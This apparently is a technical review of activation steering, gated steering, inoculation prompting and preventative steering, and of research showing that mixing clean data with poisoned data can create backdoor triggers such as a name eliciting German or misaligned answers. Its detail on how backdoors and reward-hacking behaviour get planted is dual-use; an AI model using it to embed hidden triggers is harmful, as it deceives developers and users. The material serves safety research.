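The gate helped with compassion, but with honesty the target rule damaged knowledge more than steering without a gate, because neutral tokens fell below the boundary. The mirror rule avoided most of that damage but recovered less honesty. The trade-off was worse on Qwen, where fixed addition raised honesty from 31 to 80 and the gated methods reached only 66 and 54.

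### Gates that set the strength

A gate can also adjust the strength of steering continuously. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep each steering direction fixed and learn its strength at every layer as a linear function of the current activation:

α = *w*·*h* + *b*.

They used these gates to steer for two things at once, such as Korean and humour. A gate trained alone does badly here, because the other gate has already changed the activations it reads. They therefore trained the two gates together with both interventions switched on.

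Across nine models, nine languages and 14 behaviour directions, the jointly trained gates scored 82.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 72.4 for prompting, 64.8 for separately trained gates and 49.6 for constant strengths. The score is a harmonic mean of the grades for each goal and for relevance, so failing at one goal lowers it sharply. On two Llama models, constant strengths also reduced average accuracy across four knowledge benchmarks from 70.7% to 41.6%, while the jointly trained gates reduced it to 63.9%.

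These gates are conditional in a weaker sense than Lee and colleagues' gate. The training texts all show the desired behaviours, so the gates learn how strongly to steer but are never trained to leave a prompt unsteered. Gurgurov and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulls each strength towards a constant, because otherwise the gates could shrink to almost zero. Varying the strength is also risky, because Hewitt showed that one direction can steer for different tasks at different strengths.

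GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to add a gate of almost the same form. Wang and colleagues showed that the edit pushes along *d* with strength *u*·*x*, which is the formula above without the constant *b*. The edit has no threshold, so the push disappears only when *u*·*x* is zero. Hsu and Belkin, who worked on this analysis, had earlier helped develop the gates that Gurgurov and colleagues extended, which may be why they recognised the form.

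Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that Astra's edit changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights and raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains why such a small edit helped so much. When Qwen gets stuck in a loop, its residual stream shifts in a consistent direction, and Astra edited two layers to push it the opposite way. The share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. Astra could not meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, so the edit seems to have uncovered an ability that Qwen already had.

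Takehi and colleagues call this native weight editing. Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read raw weights only in other experiments. Barry says a steering vector has the same effect as the edit. The choice of direction may therefore explain more of the gain than the gate does, although Wang and colleagues improved the edit further by training *u* and leaving *d* unchanged.

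### Missed conditions and false alarms

A gate can fail by staying closed when the condition is met (a miss) or by opening when it isn't (a false alarm). Uniform steering is like a gate that is always open, so it never misses but raises a false alarm on every prompt that doesn't meet the condition. Moving the gate's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

False alarms matter most when the condition is rare. In the earlier example, a service answers ten million prompts a day, and 1 in 10,000 contains the trigger. A gate that misses 5% of triggers and raises a false alarm on 1% of other prompts will steer 950 of the 1,000 triggered prompts and 99,990 of the rest. About 99% of the prompts it steers do not contain the trigger. Even with a gate this accurate, the developer needs a vector that does little harm to ordinary text.

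Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured both errors on harder cases. For each of four small models, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered, and another model wrote 29 variations on each. Nineteen were still harmful, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. The other ten were harmless; five kept the structure of the original request and five reused its alarming words. All the steering methods aimed to make the model refuse. They included *AlphaSteer* (2025), which learns how strongly to steer under a constraint meant to protect harmless prompts, and AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength according to a signal of harmfulness. The table gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order.

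| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 1.4 | 32.2 / 0.8 | 31.2 / 2.9 | 18.2 / 1.2 |
| Uniform steering | 95.6 / 33.2 | 89.9 / 36.8 | 88.4 / 52.2 | 87.1 / 71.6 |
| Conditional steering (Lee and colleagues) | 82.5 / 17.6 | 67.5 / 8.6 | 81.5 / 29.2 | 58.5 / 23.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 5.8 | 73.2 / 4.2 | 87.7 / 26.2 | 65.8 / 5.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 15.6 | 77.2 / 4.0 | 88.5 / 34.7 | 87.6 / 13.3 |

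Conditional steering caused far fewer false refusals than uniform steering, but the models still refused 9–29% of the harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues found refusal rates of 2–6% on everyday instructions for the three models in the earlier table. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are clearly a much harder test.

Developers need to test both general ability and refusals of harmless prompts, because a steering method can do well on one and badly on the other. On Llama, conditional steering lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.9% to 29.2%. With AlphaSteer, Mistral and Gemma refused few harmless prompts, but each model's MMLU score fell by about ten points.

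On Llama, most of the harmless prompts that conditional steering refused shared the structure of a harmful prompt, while on Gemma most shared the words of one. This suggests that the gates responded partly to surface features that went along with harm in their training examples.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

The harmful variations in *PatchBench* closely resemble known requests, yet conditional steering left 18–42% of them unrefused, compared with 4–13% under uniform steering. An unfamiliar trigger could be even harder to catch. In the earlier example, the harmful request gave the activation (5, 0) and a score of 0.8. Suppose that an unforeseen trigger in the same request moves the activation 10 units along (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to *c*. The activation becomes (11, −8). Its component along *c* is still 4, but its length has grown to 13.6, so the score falls to 0.29 and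 the gate closes, even though the request looks no less harmful along *c*.

Reversing the gate is one way to cover unforeseen conditions. Lee and colleagues built a gate that recognised one permitted topic, such as health, and steered the model towards refusing everything else. It also increased refusals on four topics absent from its training data, including gambling and malware. The approach worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others. It suits a specialised assistant, but a general assistant using it would refuse harmless requests that its developer had not foreseen.

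Another approach is to detect the unwanted behaviour rather than its cause. The token-level gate detects signs of dishonesty in the activations, so its developer does not need examples of the trigger. The researchers tested the honesty version on Llama in settings not used to fit it. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule and 75.5% with the mirror rule. Fixed addition reached 77.1%, so the steering carried over even without the gate.

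They also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. The researchers attribute this to honesty alone because, they say, neither rule measurably harms ability. But their MMLU results show that the target rule does, so some of its larger effect may come from reduced ability rather than honesty.

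The most relevant test for conditional behaviours used a Llama model that the researchers had made emergently misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with the original model's honesty direction raised honesty on MASK above its original level, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned under the target rule and 20.8% under the mirror rule.

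## Steering what a model learns during fine-tuning

Steering vectors and gates correct a behaviour that the model has already learned. A developer who controls the fine-tuning can instead try to stop the model from learning it. If the unwanted behaviour appears in only a few training examples, the developer can delete them. If most examples mix wanted and unwanted behaviour, such as well-documented code with a security hole, deleting them also removes much of what the model should learn.

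Two defences from 2025 keep all the training data. Both push the model towards the unwanted trait during training and stop afterwards. Inoculation prompting uses an instruction to do this, and preventative steering uses a steering vector.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the developer wants the model to learn to answer in capitals but not in Spanish.

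1. Take a training example. One asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ" and arrives at 72.
2. Put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." before the question. Leave the question and answer unchanged.
3. Do the same with every other example, then fine-tune as usual.
4. Remove the system prompt and test the model on ordinary requests, such as a request in English for advice on growing tomatoes.

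Without step 2, the model learns both habits and carries them over to ordinary requests. The model inoculated against Spanish almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When Tan and colleagues inoculated against capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The separation was imperfect because inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less.

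The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish likely before any training. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training answers, and if the model already gives a token probability *p*, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training should do much less to make the model speak Spanish in general. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

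To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob." and in capitals when told "You are Alice." They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. The Bob prompt worked about as well as the plain instruction to speak Spanish, which supports the explanation, but the Alice prompt worked less well than the plain instruction to use capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, put the idea into a formula. Score a trait from 0 to 100. Then

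change on ordinary prompts = *k* × (score of the training answers − score the instruction produces before training).

Here *k* is the proportion of what the model learns under the instruction that carries over to prompts without it. One of their datasets consisted of persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts. Suppose such replies score 80 for both abuse and persuasiveness, and *k* is 0.9. Suppose also that, before training, an instruction to be abusive brings the model to 70 for abuse but leaves persuasiveness at 20. Training with that instruction then raises abuse on ordinary prompts by only 9 points and persuasiveness by 54.

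The formula also predicts when inoculation will block a trait the developer wants. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues wanted GPT-4.1 mini to learn empathy but not playfulness. An instruction to be playful also makes answers more empathetic, so using that instruction for inoculation blocked both traits. Inoculation worked well when playfulness was the wanted trait and brevity the unwanted one. Across 32 comparisons, *k* was consistently close to 1.

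One recommendation is to use the inoculation prompt that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. In four of five cases, this strength correlated with how well the prompt worked, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case was a base model trained on code that cheats by passing only the visible test. None of the prompts made this model cheat before training, yet they still reduced the cheating it learned, so a prompt's strength before training cannot fully explain how well it works.

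Small changes of wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Simple prompts may also fail on more complicated misbehaviour. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a dataset of realistic cheating on which the only successful prompt borrowed heavily from the one used to generate the data. A developer with naturally occurring data would have no such prompt to borrow from. (Anthropic has found that general prompts work well in reinforcement learning.)

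Inoculation can also protect against a planted trigger. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained a special marker and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave misaligned answers when the marker was present. The marker lost most of its effect when every training example included a system prompt describing the model as evil "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt". A prompt that called the model evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective. The developer therefore has to suspect that a trigger exists, but does not need to know what it is or which examples contain it.

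### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are difference-of-means steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (to state invented things as fact). Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used the same method to compute a persona vector for evil. They asked a model questions that invite evil answers, once with a prompt telling it to be evil and once with a prompt telling it to be good. Another model discarded the answers that did not match their prompt. They then took the difference between the mean activations over the tokens of the two sets of answers.

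Subtracting this vector while the model runs makes its answers less evil. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose a training example asks how to deal with a rival at work and the answer recommends sabotage. The developer adds the evil vector to the activations at every token and trains the model on this answer as usual. After training, the developer removes the vector and asks a new question, perhaps about a quarrel with a neighbour. A model trained without the vector would have learned to give malicious advice here too, but the model trained with it is much less likely to do so.

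Adding the bad direction can make a model better behaved, though this seems odd. Let *d* be the persona vector rescaled to length 1. Suppose the model's activations normally extend 2 units along *d*, but the model would predict the malicious answers best if they extended 6 units.

- With no steering, training changes the weights until the activations extend 6 units. The model is now more malicious.
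- If the developer adds 4*d*, the activations already extend 6 units, so training has no reason to change the weights in this direction. When the developer removes the vector, the activations return to 2.
- If the developer adds 7*d*, the activations extend 9 units, which is too far. Training lowers the model's own contribution to −1, and it stays there when the vector is gone.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the middle case to explain the defence, saying that the model doesn't need to shift along that direction because of the vector. Real training adjusts many directions at once, so the weights will rarely be as clean as in this example.

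### Effects on knowledge and refusal

Teaching a model new facts is a difficult test for steering, because a new fact resembles an invented one in that the model would not have stated either before. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its original training, each phrased as 20 questions and answers. The model's accuracy on rephrased questions about these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more.

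They then used the hallucination vector in two ways, each time at the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the vector while the fine-tuned model ran reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also lowered the MMLU score. Adding it during training, which is called preventative steering, reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points, to 79%, and left the MMLU score intact. Preventative steering also had almost no effect on MMLU when the model was trained on medical data that did not encourage any bad trait.

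MMLU does not measure refusal, though, and Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that refusal changed a great deal. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination and added the hallucination vector at one layer during training. The table compares training without the vector to training with it at the highest strength they tried. The last column shows the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that the model carried out.

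| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Harmful requests carried out, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Without steering, fine-tuning had raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100, so the vector only partly suppressed the hallucination it was meant to prevent. Chen and Arditi got better suppression, perhaps because they steered at every layer. The effect on refusal was much larger. This effect was mostly for the better, possibly because the hallucination data had eroded refusal and the steering counteracted this.

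A developer cannot count on that. When Tang and colleagues used the sycophancy vector on Llama, the share of HarmBench requests the model carried out rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance with another set of unsafe prompts fell slightly. Each result comes from a single training run, so small shifts like these could be noise, but the large shifts in the table appeared in all three models.

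### Whether the two defences work in the same way

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering look like two versions of the same idea. Grant and colleagues compared them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training data with evil answers. They measured the gradient, which shows how a small change in each activation would affect the model's fit to those answers.

Without a defence, training pushed the activations further along the evil vector. Preventative steering reversed the push, as in the example where the developer adds 7*d*. Inoculation brought it close to zero. To find out whether this push is what makes a model evil, they altered it directly during undefended training and scored the resulting models for evil out of 100:

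| Push along the evil vector | Evil score |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 76 |
| Forced to point away from evil | 9 |
| Forced to point towards evil | 94 |
| Removed | 78 |

Reversing the push protected the model, but removing it made no difference. Inoculation roughly removes it and yet protects the model, so inoculation must also work in some other way. (Forcing the push in either direction eventually made the models incoherent, so this was a test of the mechanism and not a practical defence.)

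Inoculation prompts made the evil training answers easier for the model to predict, as the explanation based on surprise requires, whereas preventative steering made them harder to predict at the strengths that worked well. Preventative steering also reduced evil in models that earlier fine-tuning had made evil. Inoculation did not, although other researchers have seen it do so.

Grant and colleagues also measured the average change in activations caused by the inoculation prompts and used it as a steering vector at every layer. Training with this vector gave an evil score of 0.7, compared with 48.9 for training with the prompts. A prompt evidently does something other than add a constant to the activations, but nobody has yet fully explained what.

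### The conditionalisation objection

An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another, so it might seem well behaved simply because what it learned is tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. It affects good traits as well as bad ones, and any fixed prompt can cause it, even one unrelated to the unwanted trait.

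In the formula of Wichers and colleagues, conditionalisation means a low *k*. In the example of the abusive but persuasive replies, suppose the training prompt is an irrelevant fact that leaves abuse at 5 and persuasiveness at 20. If *k* is 0.2, abuse rises by only 15 points on ordinary prompts, against 75 if everything carried over. Persuasiveness rises by only 12 points, so most of what the developer wanted is lost too, and a developer who measured only abuse would mistake the irrelevant fact for a good defence.

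Riché and Warncke looked for this pattern in seven setups from the two original papers. In one, the training answers were in French and playful, and the developer wanted the model to learn only the French. Each question began with "Give a playful response to the following message:" during training and with a neutral instruction during testing. The fixed training instruction suppressed both the playfulness and the French. Irrelevant prompts also partly or fully suppressed some traits. When the researchers used thousands of rephrasings of the instruction, so that no single wording could become a cue, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly.

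Rephrasing was less successful with insecure code, where it restored the emergent misalignment that the fixed instruction had seemed to prevent. Even training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant." noticeably reduced emergent misalignment, though neither prompt is about behaving badly.

Irrelevant prompts suppressed some trait at least moderately in seven of nine setups, counting variants. Another setup was inconclusive, and in the one with Spanish answers in capitals, irrelevant prompts made the traits carry over better.

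Other experiments limit how much conditionalisation can explain. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than inoculation prompts. Grant and colleagues found that random sentences gave no protection against evil, though they drew from five prompts during training and report that the number of prompts and the length of training affect the result. Riché and Warncke, who ran each condition only once, believe that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well. How much conditionalisation adds seems to depend on the setup. A study that neither tests an irrelevant prompt nor measures the wanted trait cannot distinguish inoculation from conditionalisation.

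Models can also lose wanted traits under methods that don't use prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a low-rank adapter that already produces the unwanted trait. The developer freezes this adapter during training and then removes it. Averaged over nine setups, the basic version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. A modified version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more.

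Even with genuine inoculation, the model learns to show the unwanted trait when the training instruction is present. Similar prompts may bring it out too, as Dubiński and colleagues found with emergent misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that best revived the trait produced activations close to those from the inoculated training examples. This similarity predicted revival better than similarity of wording did. Testers who try only prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could therefore miss others that revive the trait.

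### Stratified inoculation prompting

If every training example carries the same instruction, the data do not show what the model should do without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation prompting. The method requires a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These examples get varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, and all the others get the inoculation prompt.

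In one of their setups, the developer wants French answers but not capitals. The model sees 5,000 training examples, 1,250 of them clean. The clean ones are repeats of only 250 distinct examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues give sample prompts in an earlier post on the method:

| Training answer | Share of training | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| French in capitals | 75% | "You write every response in ALL CAPS" |
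| Ordinary French | 6.25% | "Please act as a supportive assistant" |
| Ordinary French | 6.25% | An irrelevant fact about where snow leopards live |
| Ordinary French | 6.25% | "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only" |
| Ordinary French | 6.25% | An order not to follow the inoculation prompt |

The supportive-assistant and snow leopard prompts teach the model to use French in ordinary contexts. The last two prompts teach it not to use capitals just because a prompt mentions letter case, or even quotes the inoculation prompt while telling the model to reject it.

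In all six setups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted trait leaked less than under ordinary inoculation, including on kinds of prompt left out of training. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait, nearly as much as models trained only on clean data. Emergent misalignment was lower too in the three setups with harmful advice.

Repeating the clean examples explains part of this. But when Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often and gave every one the inoculation prompt, the results were worse on both counts, so the choice of prompts also matters. The clean examples must also show the wanted trait. When the researchers replaced them with answers that were neither French nor in capitals, the model learned hardly any French.

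A developer with real data must first find the clean examples. Mistakenly putting an ordinary prompt on an answer with the unwanted trait teaches the model to show the trait in ordinary contexts, and leakage rises substantially. Putting the inoculation prompt on a clean answer does little harm, so it is safer to inoculate every doubtful example. The researchers tested only random mistakes, and a classifier that consistently missed subtle cases of the trait could do more harm.

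The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the trait because all 3,750 training answers in capitals follow an instruction to write in capitals, and none of the clean answers do. The clean examples reduce the leak rate by training the model not to write in capitals when the instruction is absent, but they do not train it to ignore the instruction.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the trigger. One was to add the inoculation prompt to some clean answers as well. When half of the answers with the prompt were clean, the prompt brought out the unwanted trait about half as strongly as before. The other was to add a password to the prompt on the bad examples and train the model to behave well when the password was wrong or missing. The trait then appeared mostly with the correct password, which a company could delete from users' messages before they reach the model. In some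 setups the password alone brought out part of the trait, and anyone who has the weights and knows the password can still trigger it. The researchers have not tested whether the difference between triggered and ordinary behaviour lasts through further training.

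## Why training ties a behaviour to a cue: a regression model and its tests

Clean examples reduce leakage in stratified inoculation prompting, but they can also strengthen a trigger. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that some bad training data has almost no effect on its own but creates a backdoor when a developer mixes clean data into it. They call this homeopathic learning, after the false belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

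Their main example is a model that answers in German when a message contains the name Michael, although its fine-tuning data contained no German. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers, always in prompts from a user called Michael. They kept only the replies that were plain lists of integers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of them. This copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on this mixture learned to answer Michael in German.

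Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how number lists can carry a trait such as a love of cats. The teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same starting weights predicts those numbers better if it learns a similar vector, and that vector also affects its answers to ordinary questions. This explains how number lists can pass on German, but not why the data must be clean for that to happen.

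### The regression model

Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a straight-line relationship while keeping its coefficients small. Let *y* be the amount of the trait in a training response, compared with what the original model would have written. The student attributes it to two features of the example:

*y* = β_task *u* + β_trig *v* + noise.

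Here *u* is the strength of the task feature, which covers the kind of request and the format of the answer, and *v* is the strength of the trigger feature. The student learns the coefficients β_task and β_trig.

- There are *n*ₚ poisoned examples. Each has *u* = φ and *v* = *s*, and the average amount of the trait in their responses is θ.
- There are *n*_c clean examples. Each has *u* = φ√*q* and *v* = 0, and on average their responses contain none of the trait.
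- The number *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt without the trigger.

Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ(β_task² + β_trig²). The penalty λ keeps the student close to the original model, whose coefficients are both zero.

It helps to work with each feature's contribution to the response on a poisoned example, *b*_task = φβ_task and *b*_trig = *s*β_trig. The noise averages out, so the expected fit minimises

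*n*ₚ(θ − *b*_task − *b*_trig)² + *q* *n*_c *b*_task² + *a* *b*_task² + *c* *b*_trig²,

where *a* = λ/φ² and *c* = λ/*s*². The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, where any trait attributed to the task is a mistake. The last two are the penalty. Clean examples therefore have the same effect as a larger penalty on the task, and they leave the penalty on the trigger alone.

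Setting both derivatives to zero gives

*n*ₚ(θ − *b*_task − *b*_trig) = (*a* + *q* *n*_c) *b*_task = *c* *b*_trig.

So the task's contribution is *b*_trig × *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c), and the part of the trait that the fit leaves unexplained is *b*_trig × *c*/*n*ₚ. These two amounts and *b*_trig add up to θ. Dividing *b*_trig by θ gives the trigger's share of the trait:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)).

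An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the student's expected amount of the trait is *L* × θ, compared with zero for an ordinary question that doesn't mention him.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 10 poisoned examples and that λ = 1, φ = 3, *s* = 1 and *q* = 1. Then *a* = 1/9 and *c* = 1. *L* is 1/(1 + 0.1 + 9) with no clean data and 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.01) with 100 clean examples.

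| Clean examples | Share attributed to the task | Share attributed to the trigger | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Both features are present in every poisoned example, so those examples alone cannot show which one matters, and the penalty determines how the effect is split between them. The task feature is three times as strong as the trigger, so it can produce the same effect with a third of the coefficient and a ninth of the penalty, and it therefore gets nine times the trigger's share. Adding more poisoned examples hardly raises *L*, because without clean data *L* can never exceed *a*/(*a* + *c*), which is 0.10 here. The result depends on the task feature being stronger than the trigger. That is plausible when the trigger is a single name, but Clarke and colleagues assume it without measuring it.

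### Adding clean data in four settings

The model predicts that the trigger's share will rise as more clean data is added to a fixed set of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues found this with the German lists. In three other settings, they compared training on poisoned examples alone with training on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poison only, with trigger | Clean data added, with trigger | Clean data added, without trigger |
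|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Archaic bird names | The name Michael | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking | An inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Mislabelled digits | A white corner patch | Digit classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

Adding data usually means training for longer, which could itself explain the German result. But the model still gave no German answers when trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of answers were in German. The name was also necessary. When the researchers deleted names from all the training prompts in nine versions of the experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all of them, including those where it had exceeded 90%.

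The bird experiment has no teacher model, so subliminal learning cannot be the cause. The poisoned answers are 19th-century bird names that have gone out of use, and the clean answers are names from the same book that are still used. After training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, Qwen answered general questions as if it were the 19th century, but mostly when the prompt began with "Michael:". The 71.9% is probably too high, because when a human rater checked 220 answers from Gemma-3-4b-it that the judge model had counted, only about half showed a coherent persona.

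The misalignment result is the smallest of the four but the most relevant to safety. The poisoned examples show a model gaming the stated scoring rule under an inoculation prompt, and the clean ones are Qwen's own answers to similar tasks under "You are a helpful assistant." When a fifth of the training examples were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model under the same prompt. Longer training cannot explain the rise, because every training set had 970 examples. A prompt worded like the inoculation prompt, but without its request to game the score, produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time.

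The digit experiment trained a small image classifier on data that included poisoned images, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled 7. The researchers tested whether the patch also made the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, though those digits never carried the patch in training. The patch had this effect on most of these images only when the researchers had added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the share labelled 7 to 6.2%.

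This experiment also gives the most direct evidence that training first ties the behaviour to the wrong feature. After training without the clean images, the classifier labelled 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had linked the label to the digits, which stand in for the task, and including clean images in training broke that link.

### The peak and the minimum

In a training set of fixed size, more clean data means less poisoned data. The regression then predicts that *L* will be close to zero when the data is all clean or all poisoned, and highest when the poisoned fraction is √*q*/(1 + √*q*). With 30,000 number lists, the German rate was 0% in both of those cases and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned.

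The model predicts the shape of the curve correctly, but the position of the peak fits less well. The clean and poisoned prompts differ little except in the name, so *q* should be near 1 and the peak near 50%. A peak at 30% would need a *q* of about 0.18. The peak's position is uncertain, since a second set of runs peaked at 35% poisoned and reached only 36.7% with 30% poisoned.

However much clean data is added, *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), so a very small number of poisoned examples should fail. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German, 500 produced 18.0% German and 5,000 produced 72.0%. But the limit on *L* rises smoothly with *n*ₚ, so the formula fits this abrupt start only if the behaviour appears once *L* passes some threshold.

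### Which clean data has the effect

Clean data must resemble the poisoned data but lack both the trigger and the trait. In the misalignment experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the poisoned examples and replaced the clean ones with each of four public datasets. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding tasks, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with mathematics problems. Training on the poisoned examples alone gave 6.7%, so adding the mathematics problems did not increase misalignment.

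Results from the other experiments are consistent with this. The rate of the 19th-century persona was highest, at 60.1%, when the clean answers gave the modern names of the same birds. It was about 40% when they gave names of other birds, and almost zero when the clean data was general instructions. The model also produced no German when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. When they replaced half, the German rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. A developer therefore cannot rely on unrelated data to dilute a backdoor while some contrasting data remains.

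Clean examples that do contain the trigger should have the opposite effect, and the regression extends easily to them. Adding *m* such examples to the error term changes the result to

*L* = [*n*ₚ/(*n*ₚ + *m*)] / [1 + *c*/(*n*ₚ + *m*) + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)].

In the illustration with 100 clean examples, adding 10 that contain the trigger cuts the trigger's share from 0.90 to 0.47. This agrees with how Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened their trigger, but it gives the regression model little support, because any model that imitates its training data would do much the same.

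### What a linear model leaves out

One Gemma result contradicts the formula. When trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, Gemma-3-4b-it answered Michael in German 74.0% of the time in one run, and with 200,000 lists it did so 100% of the time in both runs. It never answered in German without the name. Under the regression, no number of poisoned examples should produce this result without clean ones.

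More data of both kinds should also strengthen the trigger, but it did not always. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a misaligned teacher generated the number lists. Misalignment under the trigger was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, but only 26% with 150,000 of each.

Ridge regression has a single best solution, but what a neural network learns depends on how it is trained. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and with 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, German answers appeared only when batches were large enough to hold roughly one poisoned list on average. The result also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gemma learned the German backdoor with AdamW, which scales the change to each weight separately, but never with plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not. Blank and colleagues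 saw the same pattern in subliminal learning and traced it to a few weights with very large gradients, which outweigh the small, consistent push along the steering vector unless the optimiser rescales them. Gemma may also have failed to learn the backdoor with plain gradient descent because those runs trained too little.

Some theory supports using ridge regression here. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that a ridge penalty makes a linear model rely on a feature that merely accompanies the true cause, and that without the penalty this reliance averages zero. They also showed that a network whose first layer is random and fixed behaves like a linear model with a ridge penalty. The proof does not cover language models, because they learn their own features.

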